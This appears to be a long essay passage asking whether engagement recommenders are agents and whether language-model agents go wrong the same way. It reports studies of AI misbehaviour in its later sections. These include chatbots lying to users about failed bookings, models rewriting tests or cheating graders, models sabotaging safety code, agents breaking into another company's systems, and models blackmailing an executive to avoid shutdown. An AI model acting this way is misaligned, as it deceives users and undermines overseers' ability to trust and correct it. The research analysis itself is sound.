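YouTube has run the closest thing to a direct test, a comparison of a myopic recommender with a long-horizon one. *Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems* (2019) reports a three-week live experiment. The control group got YouTube's existing ranker, which predicted immediate engagement. Another group got a ranker with the same inputs and network design that predicted total engagement over a period of days. People in this second group had sessions with more engagement time. The experiment didn't measure whether their preferences had changed.

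In 2019, Minmin Chen, who led the work on YouTube's REINFORCE system, contrasted it with one that recommends familiar content, saying "We can really lead the users towards a different state". Ditum (2019), in *How YouTube’s algorithms to keep us watching are helping to radicalise viewers*, calls this a boast with a sinister cast, and it sounds like an admission of tampering, but "state" is a technical term in reinforcement learning for the situation in which a system acts. A viewer who discovers woodworking videos is in a different state in this sense, whether or not their underlying tastes have changed.

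Spotify's experiments are more informative because they had a longer horizon and measured what the recommender gave up. Its older system recommended the podcast that a user was most likely to try. The new one gives each podcast the following score:

score = probability of a first listen × (1 + expected number of later days with a listen)

The later days are those in roughly the next two months. For example, suppose a celebrity interview show has a 10 per cent chance of a first listen, and people who try it come back on 2 later days on average. A history show has a 6 per cent chance, but people who try it come back on 9 later days. Counting the first day, the scores are 0.10 × (1 + 2) = 0.3 and 0.06 × (1 + 9) = 0.6, so the new system recommends the history show, even though the user is less likely to try it today.

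In a test across twelve countries or regions, each user got one recommendation on the home screen. Among people for whom the old and new systems could have chosen differently, the new system produced fewer first listens. But over 60 days, people spent 81 per cent more time listening to the show it had recommended. In a larger nine-week test, the new system increased total podcast listening by 1.7 per cent in the eighth week.

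Spotify's deployed recommender gave up immediate engagement for later engagement and increased engagement overall, which meets half of reallyeli's test. The other half is that the later engagement comes from a change in what people want, and Spotify's results don't establish this. The new system may just be better at finding shows that suit people's existing tastes. zdgroff allowed for this possibility, noting that introducing someone to a new YouTube channel can lead to many later clicks without changing their preferences.

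Some evidence suggests that recommendations often work by informing people. In a field experiment on a film recommendation site, Aridor, Gonçalves and colleagues (2022) separated the effect of bringing a film to people's attention from the effect of telling them how well it might suit them. The information had the stronger influence on what people watched, especially among less experienced users. In politics, informing people is harder to separate from changing what they want. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Social media algorithms shape the beliefs people form* (2026) describes a controlled experiment with about 1,500 people in which simple changes to how posts were selected and ranked affected participants' beliefs. Someone whose beliefs about immigration have changed may well click on different posts.

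Spotify's scoring method also gives little reward for the kind of tampering Russell described. It credits a recommendation only with later listening to the same show, so a recommendation gets no credit for making someone more predictable across the whole catalogue. The engineers adopted this restriction partly because of the noise. In illustrative tests, their approach needed up to 120,000 times less data than more general methods. A general method could in principle find an unexpected way of changing people, but it would need far more data.

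Kuaishou trains its retention system on a broader objective, which is to bring people back sooner. The system's published results also cover only how often people use the app.

### The missing experiment

To settle this, a platform would have to compare myopic and long-horizon recommenders on real users and measure those users' preferences independently of the feed. Nobody appears to have published such a study.

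The platform could randomly assign consenting users to one of two rankers that differ only in their horizon, as in the YouTube test, and run both for several months. Every few weeks, it would ask users to rate a sample of posts that neither ranker selected. If preferences shift equally in both groups, the shift is probably a by-product. If they shift more under the long-horizon ranker, the longer horizon caused the extra shift, but that might still be an accident.

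The platform could then give everyone the same feed for a few weeks. If people from the long-horizon group clicked on it more, or more predictably, the change in them would benefit the platform. Finally, researchers would look at the posts the long-horizon ranker had promoted despite a lower chance of an immediate click. If those posts shifted people's preferences, and the ranker stopped promoting them once its training no longer gave credit for the later clicks they led to, that would be strong evidence of tampering.

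Each part of this is feasible. Milli and colleagues measured what people wanted to see separately from what they engaged with, though only at one point in time. WIRED's *Platforms Can Optimize for Metrics Beyond Engagement* describes an experiment by Meta and outside researchers that changes Facebook's ranking for volunteers over several months. YouTube and Spotify have already run both kinds of recommender side by side, so they would mainly have to add the surveys and publish the results.

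## Is an engagement recommender an agent?

If a platform found that its recommender gave up clicks to change people's tastes, most people would probably call that recommender an agent. Without such evidence, the answer depends on the definition of "agent". Some researchers use the word freely. *An Analysis of the Interaction Between Intelligent Software Agents and Human Users* (Burr, Cristianini and Ladyman, 2018) describes the software that controls people's access to information, entertainment and shopping as driven by goals, autonomous and able to learn. But one could also describe much of this software as a formula for sorting posts.

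Both readings of the comparison with AI agents depend on how much agency recommenders have. The counterexample reading requires them to have little, and the preview reading requires them to have some.

### Three recommenders and four characteristics

Chan and colleagues list four characteristics that tend to increase a system's agency, especially in combination, rather than drawing a line between agents and everything else. Their definitions can be applied to three kinds of recommender.

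The frozen click predictor is a network that engineers train once on past clicks and then leave alone. The feed shows the posts with the highest predictions. The daily ranker also predicts immediate responses, but it retrains every night on that day's engagement. The long-horizon RL recommender learns to maximize reward over many visits, like Kuaishou's retention system. Chan and colleagues don't rate these systems, but their definitions suggest roughly the following:

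| | Frozen click predictor | Ranker retrained daily | Long-horizon RL recommender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underspecification | Low | Medium | Fairly high |
| Directness of impact | High | High | High |
| Goal-directedness | Medium | Fairly high | High |
| Long-term planning | None | Very low | High |

Underspecification is the degree to which a system can achieve a goal without concrete instructions on how to do it. Engineers specify almost all of the frozen predictor's method, which is to predict clicks and sort by the result. It only has to learn from training which posts get clicks. The daily ranker uses the same method, but it can pick up a new style of ragebait overnight, before any engineer notices it. The RL recommender gets a reward and has to discover which sequences of videos earn it. It can still only choose items from a catalogue, and can't write a post or email a user. Some newer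 designs have more freedom. *Autonomous Information Seeking* (2026) describes recommenders in which one AI agent, or several working together, replaces the conventional pipeline.

Directness of impact is how far a system's actions affect the world without human intervention. All three rate high because no employee checks a feed before the user sees it. Users can't veto a post before it reaches them, and the harms in question are largely harms to users. The high rating therefore holds even if users count as humans in the loop on the grounds that a post has no effect until somebody reads it.

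Goal-directedness is the degree to which a system acts as if it had been designed or trained to achieve a particular measurable objective. The frozen network was trained to predict accurately, and the sorting step is needed to turn its predictions into clicks. The network and sorting step together act as if pursuing clicks, but they get worse at it as tastes and topics change. Daily retraining largely fixes this. The RL recommender rates highest on goal-directedness because its training directly rewards total clicks.

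Long-term planning covers decisions that depend on one another over time, as well as predictions over a long horizon. The frozen predictor and the daily ranker both score each post as if nothing came after it. But the daily ranker's choices affect its later training data, and Krueger and colleagues showed experimentally that an outer loop can favour later rewards even when every learner is myopic. Chan and colleagues cite that work as an example of how a simple predictor can gain agency. The definition includes how a system was trained, so the RL recommender rates high whether or not it simulates the future each time it picks a video. If its horizon were only a few hours, like that of YouTube's 2019 system, a medium rating would be fairer.

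Planning therefore separates the three systems much more than directness does. Many factory robots are highly autonomous, but Chan and colleagues think they have no agency. The robots stay inside the factory and affect only the product they are making. A frozen click predictor is about as inflexible as such a robot, yet it can affect people's moods and politics as well as their clicks. The reach of a machine's effects seems to depend mostly on where people put it, so reach is a poor guide to agency.

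### Predicting a feed as if it had goals

In *Intentional Systems*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1971) offers a way to talk about a machine's goals without first settling whether it really has any. He describes three ways to predict what a chess computer will do. From the physical stance, one works out what the electricity in its circuits will do. From the design stance, one follows its program and assumes nothing breaks. From the intentional stance, one supposes the computer has certain goals and information, then works out the most rational move.

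Dennett thought the best chess computers were already too complex for even their designers to predict from the program, so an opponent's best hope was to treat the machine like an intelligent player. On his account, a system counts as intentional if ascribing beliefs and desires to it helps explain and predict its behaviour.

Dennett expects the intentional stance to work when a system is probably well designed for some goal and the other stances are impractical. Both conditions roughly hold for an outsider looking at a feed. X's published weights allow some prediction from the design stance, but outsiders don't have the probabilities the weights are applied to. Someone who wants their posts to spread may do better to assume that the feed "wants" replies and write what people will reply to. This works even for a frozen predictor, as long as users behave much as they did in its training data.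 If users lose interest in a topic, a system that wanted clicks would stop showing it, but the frozen predictor may keep showing it.

The stance is most helpful for deciding which goals to ascribe. We can predict a myopic ranker's choices fairly well by assuming that it wants immediate engagement. Assuming that it also wants to make users more extreme makes the predictions worse, because we would then expect it to sometimes pass over a likely click today. A long-horizon recommender might do that. reallyeli's proposed test would show whether the more elaborate goal is needed.

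Many worry that the intentional stance fits almost anything, including a thermostat that "wants" the room to be warm. Bennett's *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* discusses a stricter requirement called the unity condition, under which attributing a goal should reveal something common to a system's behaviors that a mechanistic account would miss. For example, an animal looks for food in many different ways, triggered by different things it senses. Saying that it is seeking food shows what these behaviors have in common, which a physiological account is unlikely to do. A thermostat does badly by this standard because one simple mechanism explains everything it does. A myopic feed does only a little better. It shows angry posts to one person and gardens to another, and the goal of engagement explains both, but so does the scoring formula. Attributing a goal would explain more about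 an RL recommender that had found a strategy nobody wrote down.

### Would it change if its actions had different effects?

*Discovering Agents* proposes a test that depends less on the observer's convenience. Roughly, an agent is a system that would adapt its policy if its actions had different effects on the world. A rock may happen to be the right size to block a pipe, but it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider, so it isn't an agent. A firm that sets prices to maximize profit would change them if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

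The paper's main example is a mouse that can go left or right on an icy floor. It slips the wrong way a quarter of the time, and the cheese is on the right 90 per cent of the time. Going right finds the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. If someone changes the odds so that the cheese is on the right only 10 per cent of the time, the probability drops to 0.3, and a mouse that learns of the change will go left. This change of policy is evidence that the mouse was going right to get the cheese.

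The same experiment works on a feed. Suppose 4 per cent of viewers reply to complaints about cyclists and 1 per cent reply to photos of gardens, so a feed that ranks by replies puts complaints first. Then people's habits change and the two percentages swap. The frozen predictor keeps putting complaints first indefinitely. Suppose the daily ranker's predictions are simple averages over the last ten days. After five days the two predictions are equal at 2.5 per cent, and after six the garden leads by 2.8 to 2.2. (This only works if the feed keeps showing some posts of each kind, because otherwise it has no new records to learn from.)

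So the frozen predictor fails the test, while the retraining loop passes it, at least for immediate replies. The retraining loop could still fail for other effects. If complaints began to make people leave the platform three months later, the daily records wouldn't connect those departures with the complaints. An outer loop of long A/B tests might detect the connection, and would then count as an agent with respect to retention even though the ranker inside it does not.

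A long-horizon RL recommender also fails the causal test once its training stops. *Discovering Agents* counts the RL training process as an agent but generally not the finished policy, which can no longer adapt. This conflicts with the four characteristics, since a frozen long-horizon recommender rates well on all of them. The test also passes a daily click ranker that barely plans. A frozen policy could still carry out a long-term strategy that it learned earlier, so failing the test doesn't make a system safe.

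The line between frozen and adaptive systems is also blurry, because it depends on whether the system includes the process that created it. A thermostat wouldn't adapt if its heater started cooling the room, but its designers would have built it differently had they known it would do so. *Discovering Agents* therefore counts the thermostat and the process that created it, taken together, as an agent. A frozen click predictor also counts as an agent if one includes its original training, since different clicks would have produced a different network. Daily retraining keeps that training process running.

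Rankers like X's are also hard to classify because they take a user's recent actions as input. If someone stops replying to complaints, the ranker may show them fewer complaints even if its network is frozen. One could call this a new policy for that user or the old policy with new inputs. *Discovering Agents* accepts that what counts as a decision or a goal depends on which variables the modeller includes.

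The test is weaker at showing that a recommender aims to change its users. According to the paper, if a recommender adapts to how people are influenced, one can interpret it as influencing them in a goal-directed way. But a myopic retraining loop would also adapt, so the test is too broad in the same way as Kasirzadeh and Evans's definition of user tampering.

To many readers, "agent" implies much more than the causal test can show. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Discovering Agents* proposed "consequentialist" instead, meaning something that acts because of the consequences. That would be a good name for what the retraining loop and the mouse have in common.

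### Is the company the real optimizer?

One could instead argue that the company is the optimizer and the ranking software is just its tool, because the company's staff choose the metric, decide what to test and ship the version that wins.

The history of these platforms supports this argument. YouTube's switch to watch time reduced views, so a system that optimized only for views would never have made it. Facebook's staff stopped rewarding angry reactions because of the posts that attracted them. In both cases people responded to effects that their rankers could not take into account. The company therefore passes the causal test too, and for a wider range of effects than the retraining loop does.

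The recommender and the staff who run it also adapt in more ways together than the recommender does alone. *Agency from a causal perspective*, by MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, uses Dennett's distinction between agents that adapt by evolution, by experience, by planning and by learning from others. A/B testing is a bit like evolution, and daily retraining is learning from experience. The staff can adapt in both of these ways, and they can also plan and learn from others by copying a competitor.

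Still, a company is made up of many people with different aims, and it isn't obvious that they form one agent. In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) treat a group as a collective agent if its behaviour can be predicted by viewing its joint actions as rational and goal-directed. One of their examples is actor-critic learning, a common form of RL in which a critic is trained to predict rewards accurately and an actor chooses whatever the critic scores highly. Neither part maximizes the actual reward, but Jørgensen and colleagues prove that, in a simple one-step case, the pair can be accurately modelled as a single agent that does. A platform may work similarly, with analysts who try to measure engagement accurately and engineers who try to improve the analysts' numbers.

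They also prove that if none of the parts behind a decision changes its behaviour in response to changes elsewhere, the parts can't combine into an agent in any interesting sense. The proof assumes, among other things, that the simplified model keeps all the information the decision is based on. The word "interesting" is needed because anything, even a rock, counts as maximizing a goal that every outcome satisfies equally. For a platform, this suggests that a frozen retrieval system, a frozen ranker and fixed weights don't become an agent just by being connected. Some part of the arrangement, whether software or staff, has to adapt.

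How well a group can be modelled as a single agent also depends on how it makes decisions. Jørgensen and colleagues simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total, who voted on how much to pollute. They then changed the citizens' preferences and tried to predict the results by treating each country as one agent. Compared with assuming that nothing would change, this reduced the prediction error by 88.6 per cent when countries used the median vote, but increased it by 9.3 per cent when a randomly chosen citizen decided. By analogy, a company that always ships whichever version gets the most engagement is easier to model as an engagement maximizer than one whose decision depends on which executive is in the room.

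So the company is a plausible agent, but we still have to consider the software. The company's staff don't choose which complaint about cyclists to show a particular person, and they may not know why a winning version won. If retraining and tuning do push short-term rankers towards manipulation, as Carroll, Chan and colleagues think they might, this process would produce the means of pursuing the company's goal of profit.

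This changes what "misaligned" means for a feed. Chan and colleagues draw on principal-agent theory, the branch of economics that deals with delegating a task to someone with different incentives and information. Users delegate the choice of posts to the company, and the company delegates it to its software. When YouTube's recommender rewarded clickbait, the software was failing both the company and the viewers. When a feed keeps people scrolling after they stop enjoying it and sells more advertising, it may be doing what the company wants.

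Russell's diagnosis of a wrong objective fits the clickbait case well but the advertising case less well, because a company that profits from the extra scrolling has little reason to correct the objective. *A phylogeny of agents* makes the similar point that an economist might call an AI firm well aligned if it obeys the law and maximizes shareholder value, while someone who ascribed a different kind of agency to the firm might not. But a platform can cause harm without a conflict of interest, as the well-meaning platform in Kleinberg and colleagues' model does.

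### Does calling software an agent excuse the people behind it?

Some critics call AI agency a myth that hides the people who design these systems and the often exploitative labor behind them. Blaming "the algorithm" for polarizing a country, for example, may excuse the people at the company. Chan and colleagues share these concerns but still use the term, because they think people who rule out agency in software altogether won't notice when they are handing their own decisions over to it. They also want to counter the belief that developers fully control what their systems do.

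Their main reply is that agency and responsibility are separate. An employee is an agent, yet an employer can be liable for negligent hiring when that employee causes harm. Dennett also separates the two, arguing that treating a chess computer as if it had goals is a practical decision unrelated to the computer's place in the moral community. A survey that Chan and colleagues cite offers a little evidence that ordinary people can make the same distinction. Respondents asked about fictional AI robots tended to hold the developers morally responsible.

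The reply is philosophically sound, but the law doesn't always separate the two so clearly. According to Carroll, Chan and colleagues, market manipulation is illegal in the United States only if it is intentional, but the United Kingdom doesn't require intent. Most American laws against deceptive trade practices don't require intent either, though courts still treat it as important evidence. If a recommender learned to tamper with its users, its developers could truthfully say that nobody intended it, and a law requiring human intent might leave no one liable. The comparison with negligent hiring suggests that a better standard is whether the company took reasonable care to find out what its recommender was doing to people.

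Chan and colleagues also want people to look beyond individual developers to the economic incentives and company culture that influence them. This is more consistent with treating the company as the optimizer than blaming a single engineer would be.

### The model, the training loop or the firm

If the agent is the model, the network is the thing to study. Researchers can test it for signs of planning, and their findings stay valid as long as its weights don't change. Engineers can fix a bad model by replacing it.

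If the agent is the training loop, an audit of one model may be out of date by the next morning. Replacing the network would achieve little, because the new one would learn from similar records and be judged by the same metric. Engineers would have to change the metric, the time horizon, the data or the rule for choosing which version to keep. They could also stop retraining, but the feed would gradually go stale.

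If the agent is the firm, even a better metric may not last, because the firm can drop it when it costs too much money. Liability, regulation and different sources of revenue then matter more than the details of the algorithm. A firm can also resist change in ways that a feed can't. MacDermott and colleagues describe content recommenders as somewhat goal-directed but with no drive to preserve themselves. Companies, by contrast, work hard to stay in business and can lobby against rules that threaten their income. But the people who run a company can understand a complaint and decide to act on it.

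The choice also affects what we can learn about AI agents from feeds. The counterexample reading is strongest if one looks only at the model, since a myopic ranker has very little agency. It is much weaker if the agent is the firm, because the harm then involves plenty of planning, most of it by people. The training loop is the most relevant of the three to the preview reading, because it can raise a metric in ways nobody at the company had thought of.

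## Do language-model agents go wrong in the same way?

Developers train a chatbot in a loop much like the one behind a recommendation feed. The model writes answers, something scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more common. If the shared-mechanism claim is right, we should be able to trace a language model's bad behaviour to a gap between the score and what its developers wanted. Flattery and cheating on tests fit this explanation well, but the blackmail in the best-known experiment on AI agents mostly doesn't.

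### A chatbot trained on thumbs-up

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The update made the model sycophantic, so that it flattered people and agreed with them too readily. The model also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. OpenAI finished the release on a Friday and began withdrawing it the following Monday.

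OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the company's explanation. OpenAI trains its chatbots with RL on several weighted reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

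The arithmetic is similar to that of X's scoring formula. In an invented example, someone asks for an opinion on a bad business plan. A candid answer scores 0.9 on the main signal and 0.5 on user approval, while a flattering one scores 0.7 and 0.8. If approval has 20 per cent of the total weight, the candid answer wins by 0.82 to 0.72. The two tie at 40 per cent, and at 50 per cent the flattering answer wins by 0.75 to 0.70. The wrong weights make a ranker pick the wrong post from those that people have already written, but in RL they change how the model writes, so the flattery can turn up in conversations unlike any in its training.

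OpenAI's release process failed too. Some of its expert testers thought the new model felt slightly off, but A/B tests showed that users liked it, so the company released it. None of the tests it used to decide on a release measured sycophancy.

This is good evidence for the shared-mechanism claim, though it doesn't isolate the cause. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent information, and OpenAI reversed all the changes together. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment.

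In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction instead. YouTube similarly replaced views with watch time and then with surveys. But optimizing over a longer period can also reward a system for changing its users, as the simulated recommenders showed. A chatbot could keep people satisfied for months either by giving good advice or by making them depend on it.

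### Two users in a hundred

Training on approval can produce much worse behaviour than flattery. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small safety-trained model, on ratings from simulated users (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*). In each round, the model talked to users, and training then made well-rated answers more likely and badly rated ones less likely. The updated model then talked to more users. Williams, Carroll and colleagues note that platforms commonly train recommenders this way.

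In one setting, a user asked the model to book a flight, but the booking tool failed. The user couldn't see the error and tended to give a thumbs-down if the model mentioned it, so the model learned to say that the booking had gone through, or to ask whether the user really wanted to visit New York in this weather. In another, users told a therapist-like chatbot that they were tempted by drugs, theft or violence. They liked answers that encouraged them, and within a few rounds the model was giving such answers.

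Most real people probably wouldn't reward such answers, so the researchers changed the therapy setting to one where only 2 per cent of users did. The model learned to encourage those users and to give everyone else ordinary advice. It told the two groups apart by background details in the conversation. In the main experiment, these details hinted that the 2 per cent were gullible, but the result also held without those hints.

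Harm to so few people hardly shows up in an average. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a harmful answer raises the chance of a thumbs-up from 20 to 90 per cent among the exploitable 2 per cent. The overall approval rate then rises by only 1.4 percentage points. In the experiment, standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference between this model and the original.

Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulated recommender also learned to treat different users differently, but it needed a long horizon to gain from tampering with their tastes. The chatbots did harm in conversations of one or two turns. Williams and colleagues tried training over as many as ten steps, but this was too unstable to make the behaviour much worse. A chatbot that lies about a booking gets a thumbs-up immediately. It can write whatever will please a particular person, so it has more ways than a ranker to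 exploit a flaw in the feedback without planning ahead.

One setting was closer to user tampering. Users who were undecided about doing something harmful, such as starting smoking, asked the model for advice. Those who went ahead had a good experience and gave higher ratings later in the conversation. The model learned to leave out the risks, which made users more likely to go ahead. Williams and colleagues admit that this set-up is unrealistic, and they ran no experiments with real users.

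Their attempts to fix the problem had limited success. Adding ordinary safety examples, up to 75 per cent of the training data, improved the therapy chatbot's scores on safety tests but did little to improve its behaviour. Using a second model to discard harmful conversations before training worked better in some settings. In the booking task, though, the model being trained stopped lying about bookings and started talking people out of making them, which the second model was less likely to detect.

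### From flattery to cheating

Flattering users to get a thumbs-up is a kind of reward hacking, which means scoring well on the training measure in a way its designers did not intend. Agents that write software can do more drastic things. Developers often reward them for passing unit tests, small programs that check whether code works, and an agent that can edit files may be able to change the tests. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) puts sycophancy and test-rewriting on a single scale. At one end, a model exaggerates features that scorers like, such as length or politeness. Further along, it fakes its reasoning or exploits flaws that its evaluator fails to notice. At the far end, it interferes with the tests and logs themselves.

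Wang and colleagues trace all of this to scores that compress many human concerns into one number. This is the shared-mechanism claim applied to language models, but it is hard to test because almost any bad answer with a high score counts as exploiting a gap between the score and those concerns. A stricter definition makes the claim easier to test.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, use a definition of reward hacking from earlier work by Laidlaw and colleagues. The proxy and the true reward must be positively correlated in the situations that a reference policy, such as the model before RL, encounters. Reward hacking occurs if training on the proxy then produces a policy that earns less true reward than the reference policy did. By this definition, a model that picks up a few flattering phrases while becoming more useful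 overall isn't reward hacking.

Liu and colleagues also prove a limit on how bad things can get:

gain in true reward ≥ rP − √(1 − r²) × √(D − P²)

Here P is the gain in the proxy, and D measures how far the new policy's behaviour has moved from the reference policy's. Each reward is in units of its standard deviation under the reference policy. Suppose r is 0.6 and P is 1. If D is 1.25, the right-hand side is 0.6 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.2, so the true reward must have risen. If D is 2, it is 0.6 − 0.8 × 1 = −0.2, so the true reward may have fallen. A given gain in the proxy is therefore safer when it comes from a smaller change in behaviour.

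The proof applies to policies that write code as well as those that rank posts, but it assumes that the new policy never does anything the reference policy had no chance of doing. A ranker will rarely do something entirely new, but an agent with access to a computer has far more opportunity to do so.

*Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* reports that models trained with RL in four games with hidden flaws often learned to exploit the flaws without being told to. One of the flaws was a faulty proxy.

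### When cheating spreads

In November 2025, researchers at Anthropic published *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues). They gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on coding tests, then trained it with reinforcement learning on real coding tasks that were vulnerable to those cheats. One cheat was to make the program exit early with a code that signals success.

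The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected. At about the same point in training, it also got worse on tests unrelated to passing coding tasks. It cooperated with malicious characters and reasoned about hiding its aims. When the researchers asked it to help write code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12 per cent of the time.

Optimizing a proxy explains the cheating well, but it doesn't fully explain the sabotage, because the coding reward gave no credit for sabotaging safety research. The model seems to have generalized from cheating to other kinds of bad behaviour.

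In a further experiment that supports this interpretation, the researchers added a line to the training prompt that presented reward hacking as acceptable. The model still cheated almost every time, but the broader misalignment fell by 75 to 90 per cent. Since the reward and the cheating stayed much the same, the broader misalignment must have depended on something besides the proxy. A plausible explanation is that the model had learned from human text that people who cheat against the rules tend to do other bad things, and that this association did not apply when cheating was allowed.

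Feeds have no obvious counterpart to this. A ranker that puts too much weight on replies can fill X with ragebait, but it won't obstruct an audit as a result.

The experiment shows that this kind of spread can happen, but it doesn't show how often, because the researchers supplied the cheats and picked tasks where the cheats would work. Ordinary safety training in chat-style conversations made the model behave well in similar conversations, but much of the misalignment remained when it acted as an agent. Williams and colleagues had also found that safety training could improve test results more than behaviour.

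### Learning what the grader wants

A model can also learn a general habit of working out what earns reward and doing it, which Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. Reward hacking doesn't require this habit, since a model that always skips difficult tests may be repeating a trick without any idea of a grader, the automated process that scores its work. A reward-seeking model may also behave perfectly as long as it believes the grader rewards good behaviour.

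The researchers changed what a model believed about its grader to tell reward-seeking from good behaviour. They trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task at all costs and company leaders who insist on honesty. In the other copy's documents, the grader rewards honesty and the leaders want the task finished at all costs. The documents never showed a model acting on this information, so the copies couldn't imitate what they had read.

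Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, although it couldn't finish its coding task without the tool. The researchers ran this test on an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3 from the same RL run, which included no safety training. The table gives the share of runs in which the model broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
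|---|---|---|---|
| Early in RL | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in RL | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

By the end of the run, whether the model kept its word depended largely on what it believed the grader would reward. The experiment resembles the test for agency in *Discovering Agents*, except that the researchers changed only the model's beliefs about the effects of its actions.

To check whether the later model was simply better at absorbing documents, the researchers used harmless questions of coding style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. The documents set the grader's preference against that of users, company leaders or a fictional EU law. As RL went on, the model increasingly followed the grader over each of the others. Its choices changed much less when the documents set two of the others against each other. Other researchers had trained a version of the open model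 gpt-oss-120b to reward hack. On one style question, that version favoured the grader by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original.

These results come from a single RL run and mostly short coding tasks, and the trend was weak or unclear on some tasks. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried the same method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after RL, and did not find the effect. The original researchers had to adjust their method a good deal before it worked reliably, so the null result could mean that the documents didn't influence the model as intended. It could also mean that RL doesn't always make a model reward-seeking, perhaps because some models get much less RL or a narrower kind.

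Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes current misalignment as "still somewhat incoherent" but increasingly like a drive to perform well in training and evaluations. Its examples include models that write the expected test answers into their code or play down problems in their work.

### Why varied training may make it worse

A habit doesn't have to cause high scores to become more common during RL. It only has to go along with them. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) measures this with an equation named after George Price, who used it to study evolution. For a trait that one can see in a model's answers, it reduces to:

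change in the trait = Cov(ω, s)

Here s is how strongly an answer shows the trait, and ω is the answer's new probability divided by its old one. The covariance is positive if answers with the trait gain more probability than answers without it. Suppose 10 per cent of a model's answers mention the grader, and a round of training makes each of those answers 1.5 times as likely. The covariance is 0.1 × 1.5 − 0.1 = 0.05, so the share rises from 10 to 15 per cent. The share rises whether thinking about the grader improved the answers or merely occurred in the better ones.

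*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) offers a related framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait spread. It predicts that, for the same amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

For example, suppose a model makes 10,000 attempts at one kind of coding task. It could earn reward on any of them by deleting a particular test or by working out what the grader checks. If the developers instead spread the attempts evenly over 100 kinds of task, each with its own loophole, the model could use each specific trick on only 100 attempts, but it could still work out what the grader checks on all 10,000.

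Varied training, which developers normally want because it makes models more capable, may also favor reward-seeking over narrower tricks. *Physics of RL* studies the same question in a toy model. In that model, the rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more varied training has to be before it dominates. Each tenfold drop in the starting probability can be offset by multiplying the variety by roughly the same factor. But the toy model assumes that what a model learns about reward in one environment carries over to others, and it can't show how far this is true of real models.

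A feed ranker has one task and one scoring rule, so it is under very little of this pressure. It also has no general concept of a grader to apply elsewhere.

### Agents that broke in to learn the scoring

An incident in July 2026 looks like reward-seeking outside an experiment. Agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, investigated and reported in August that about 700 agents had joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be finding out how the evaluation was scored, more than stealing the answers.

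This behavior fits a trained proxy better than most alternatives. No user asked the agents to attack Hugging Face, and we would expect a model that RL had taught to look for the grader to find out how the scoring works. *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) cites the break-in as an example of reward hacking causing a real incident.

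However, investigators have to infer an agent's motive largely from what it did and wrote, and what a model writes about its reasons can be misleading. When Williams and colleagues let their therapy chatbot reason before replying, it nearly always justified its harmful advice as good for the user. To establish that RL caused the break-in, researchers would want to compare the model before and after the relevant training.

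The incident also differs from anything a feed does. A feed raises replies by doing its job of showing posts, whereas the agents left their assigned task to look for information about how the score was calculated. Proxy optimization may explain why they did this, but they could do it only because they were able to plan, use tools and work together.

### Blackmail that nobody rewarded

The experiments in Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) are much harder to explain as proxy optimization. Lynch, Wright and colleagues gave 16 models from several developers control of email accounts at fictional companies. In one scenario, the model read that an executive was having an affair and was about to shut it down and replace it. In 96 per cent of runs, Claude Opus 4 threatened to reveal the affair. In another scenario, models passed confidential documents to a competitor.

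The researchers varied whether the company's plans conflicted with the goal in the model's instructions and whether the company was going to replace the model. Either the conflict or the planned replacement was enough to produce harmful acts in at least some models. When they removed both from the scenario with the confidential documents, the models almost never leaked anything.

Nobody has identified a reward for blackmail in these models' training, so it is unclear what a trained proxy could explain here. Calling the instructions a proxy stretches the claim, because the flawed objective is then a sentence someone wrote in a prompt, and no training process selected for high values of it. On that reading, a model told to promote American competitiveness may sacrifice the executive's privacy because the instructions don't mention it, as in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem. This still doesn't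 explain why some models blackmailed the executive when their replacement would have pursued the same goal.

Another possible explanation is imitation. Language models have learned from many stories, including some about machines that refuse to be switched off. The scenario reads like a story that mentions the affair early so that a character can use it later, and a model that continues the story in the expected way will use it. This would explain why models from competing companies behaved alike, since they were trained with different reward signals but on much the same human text.

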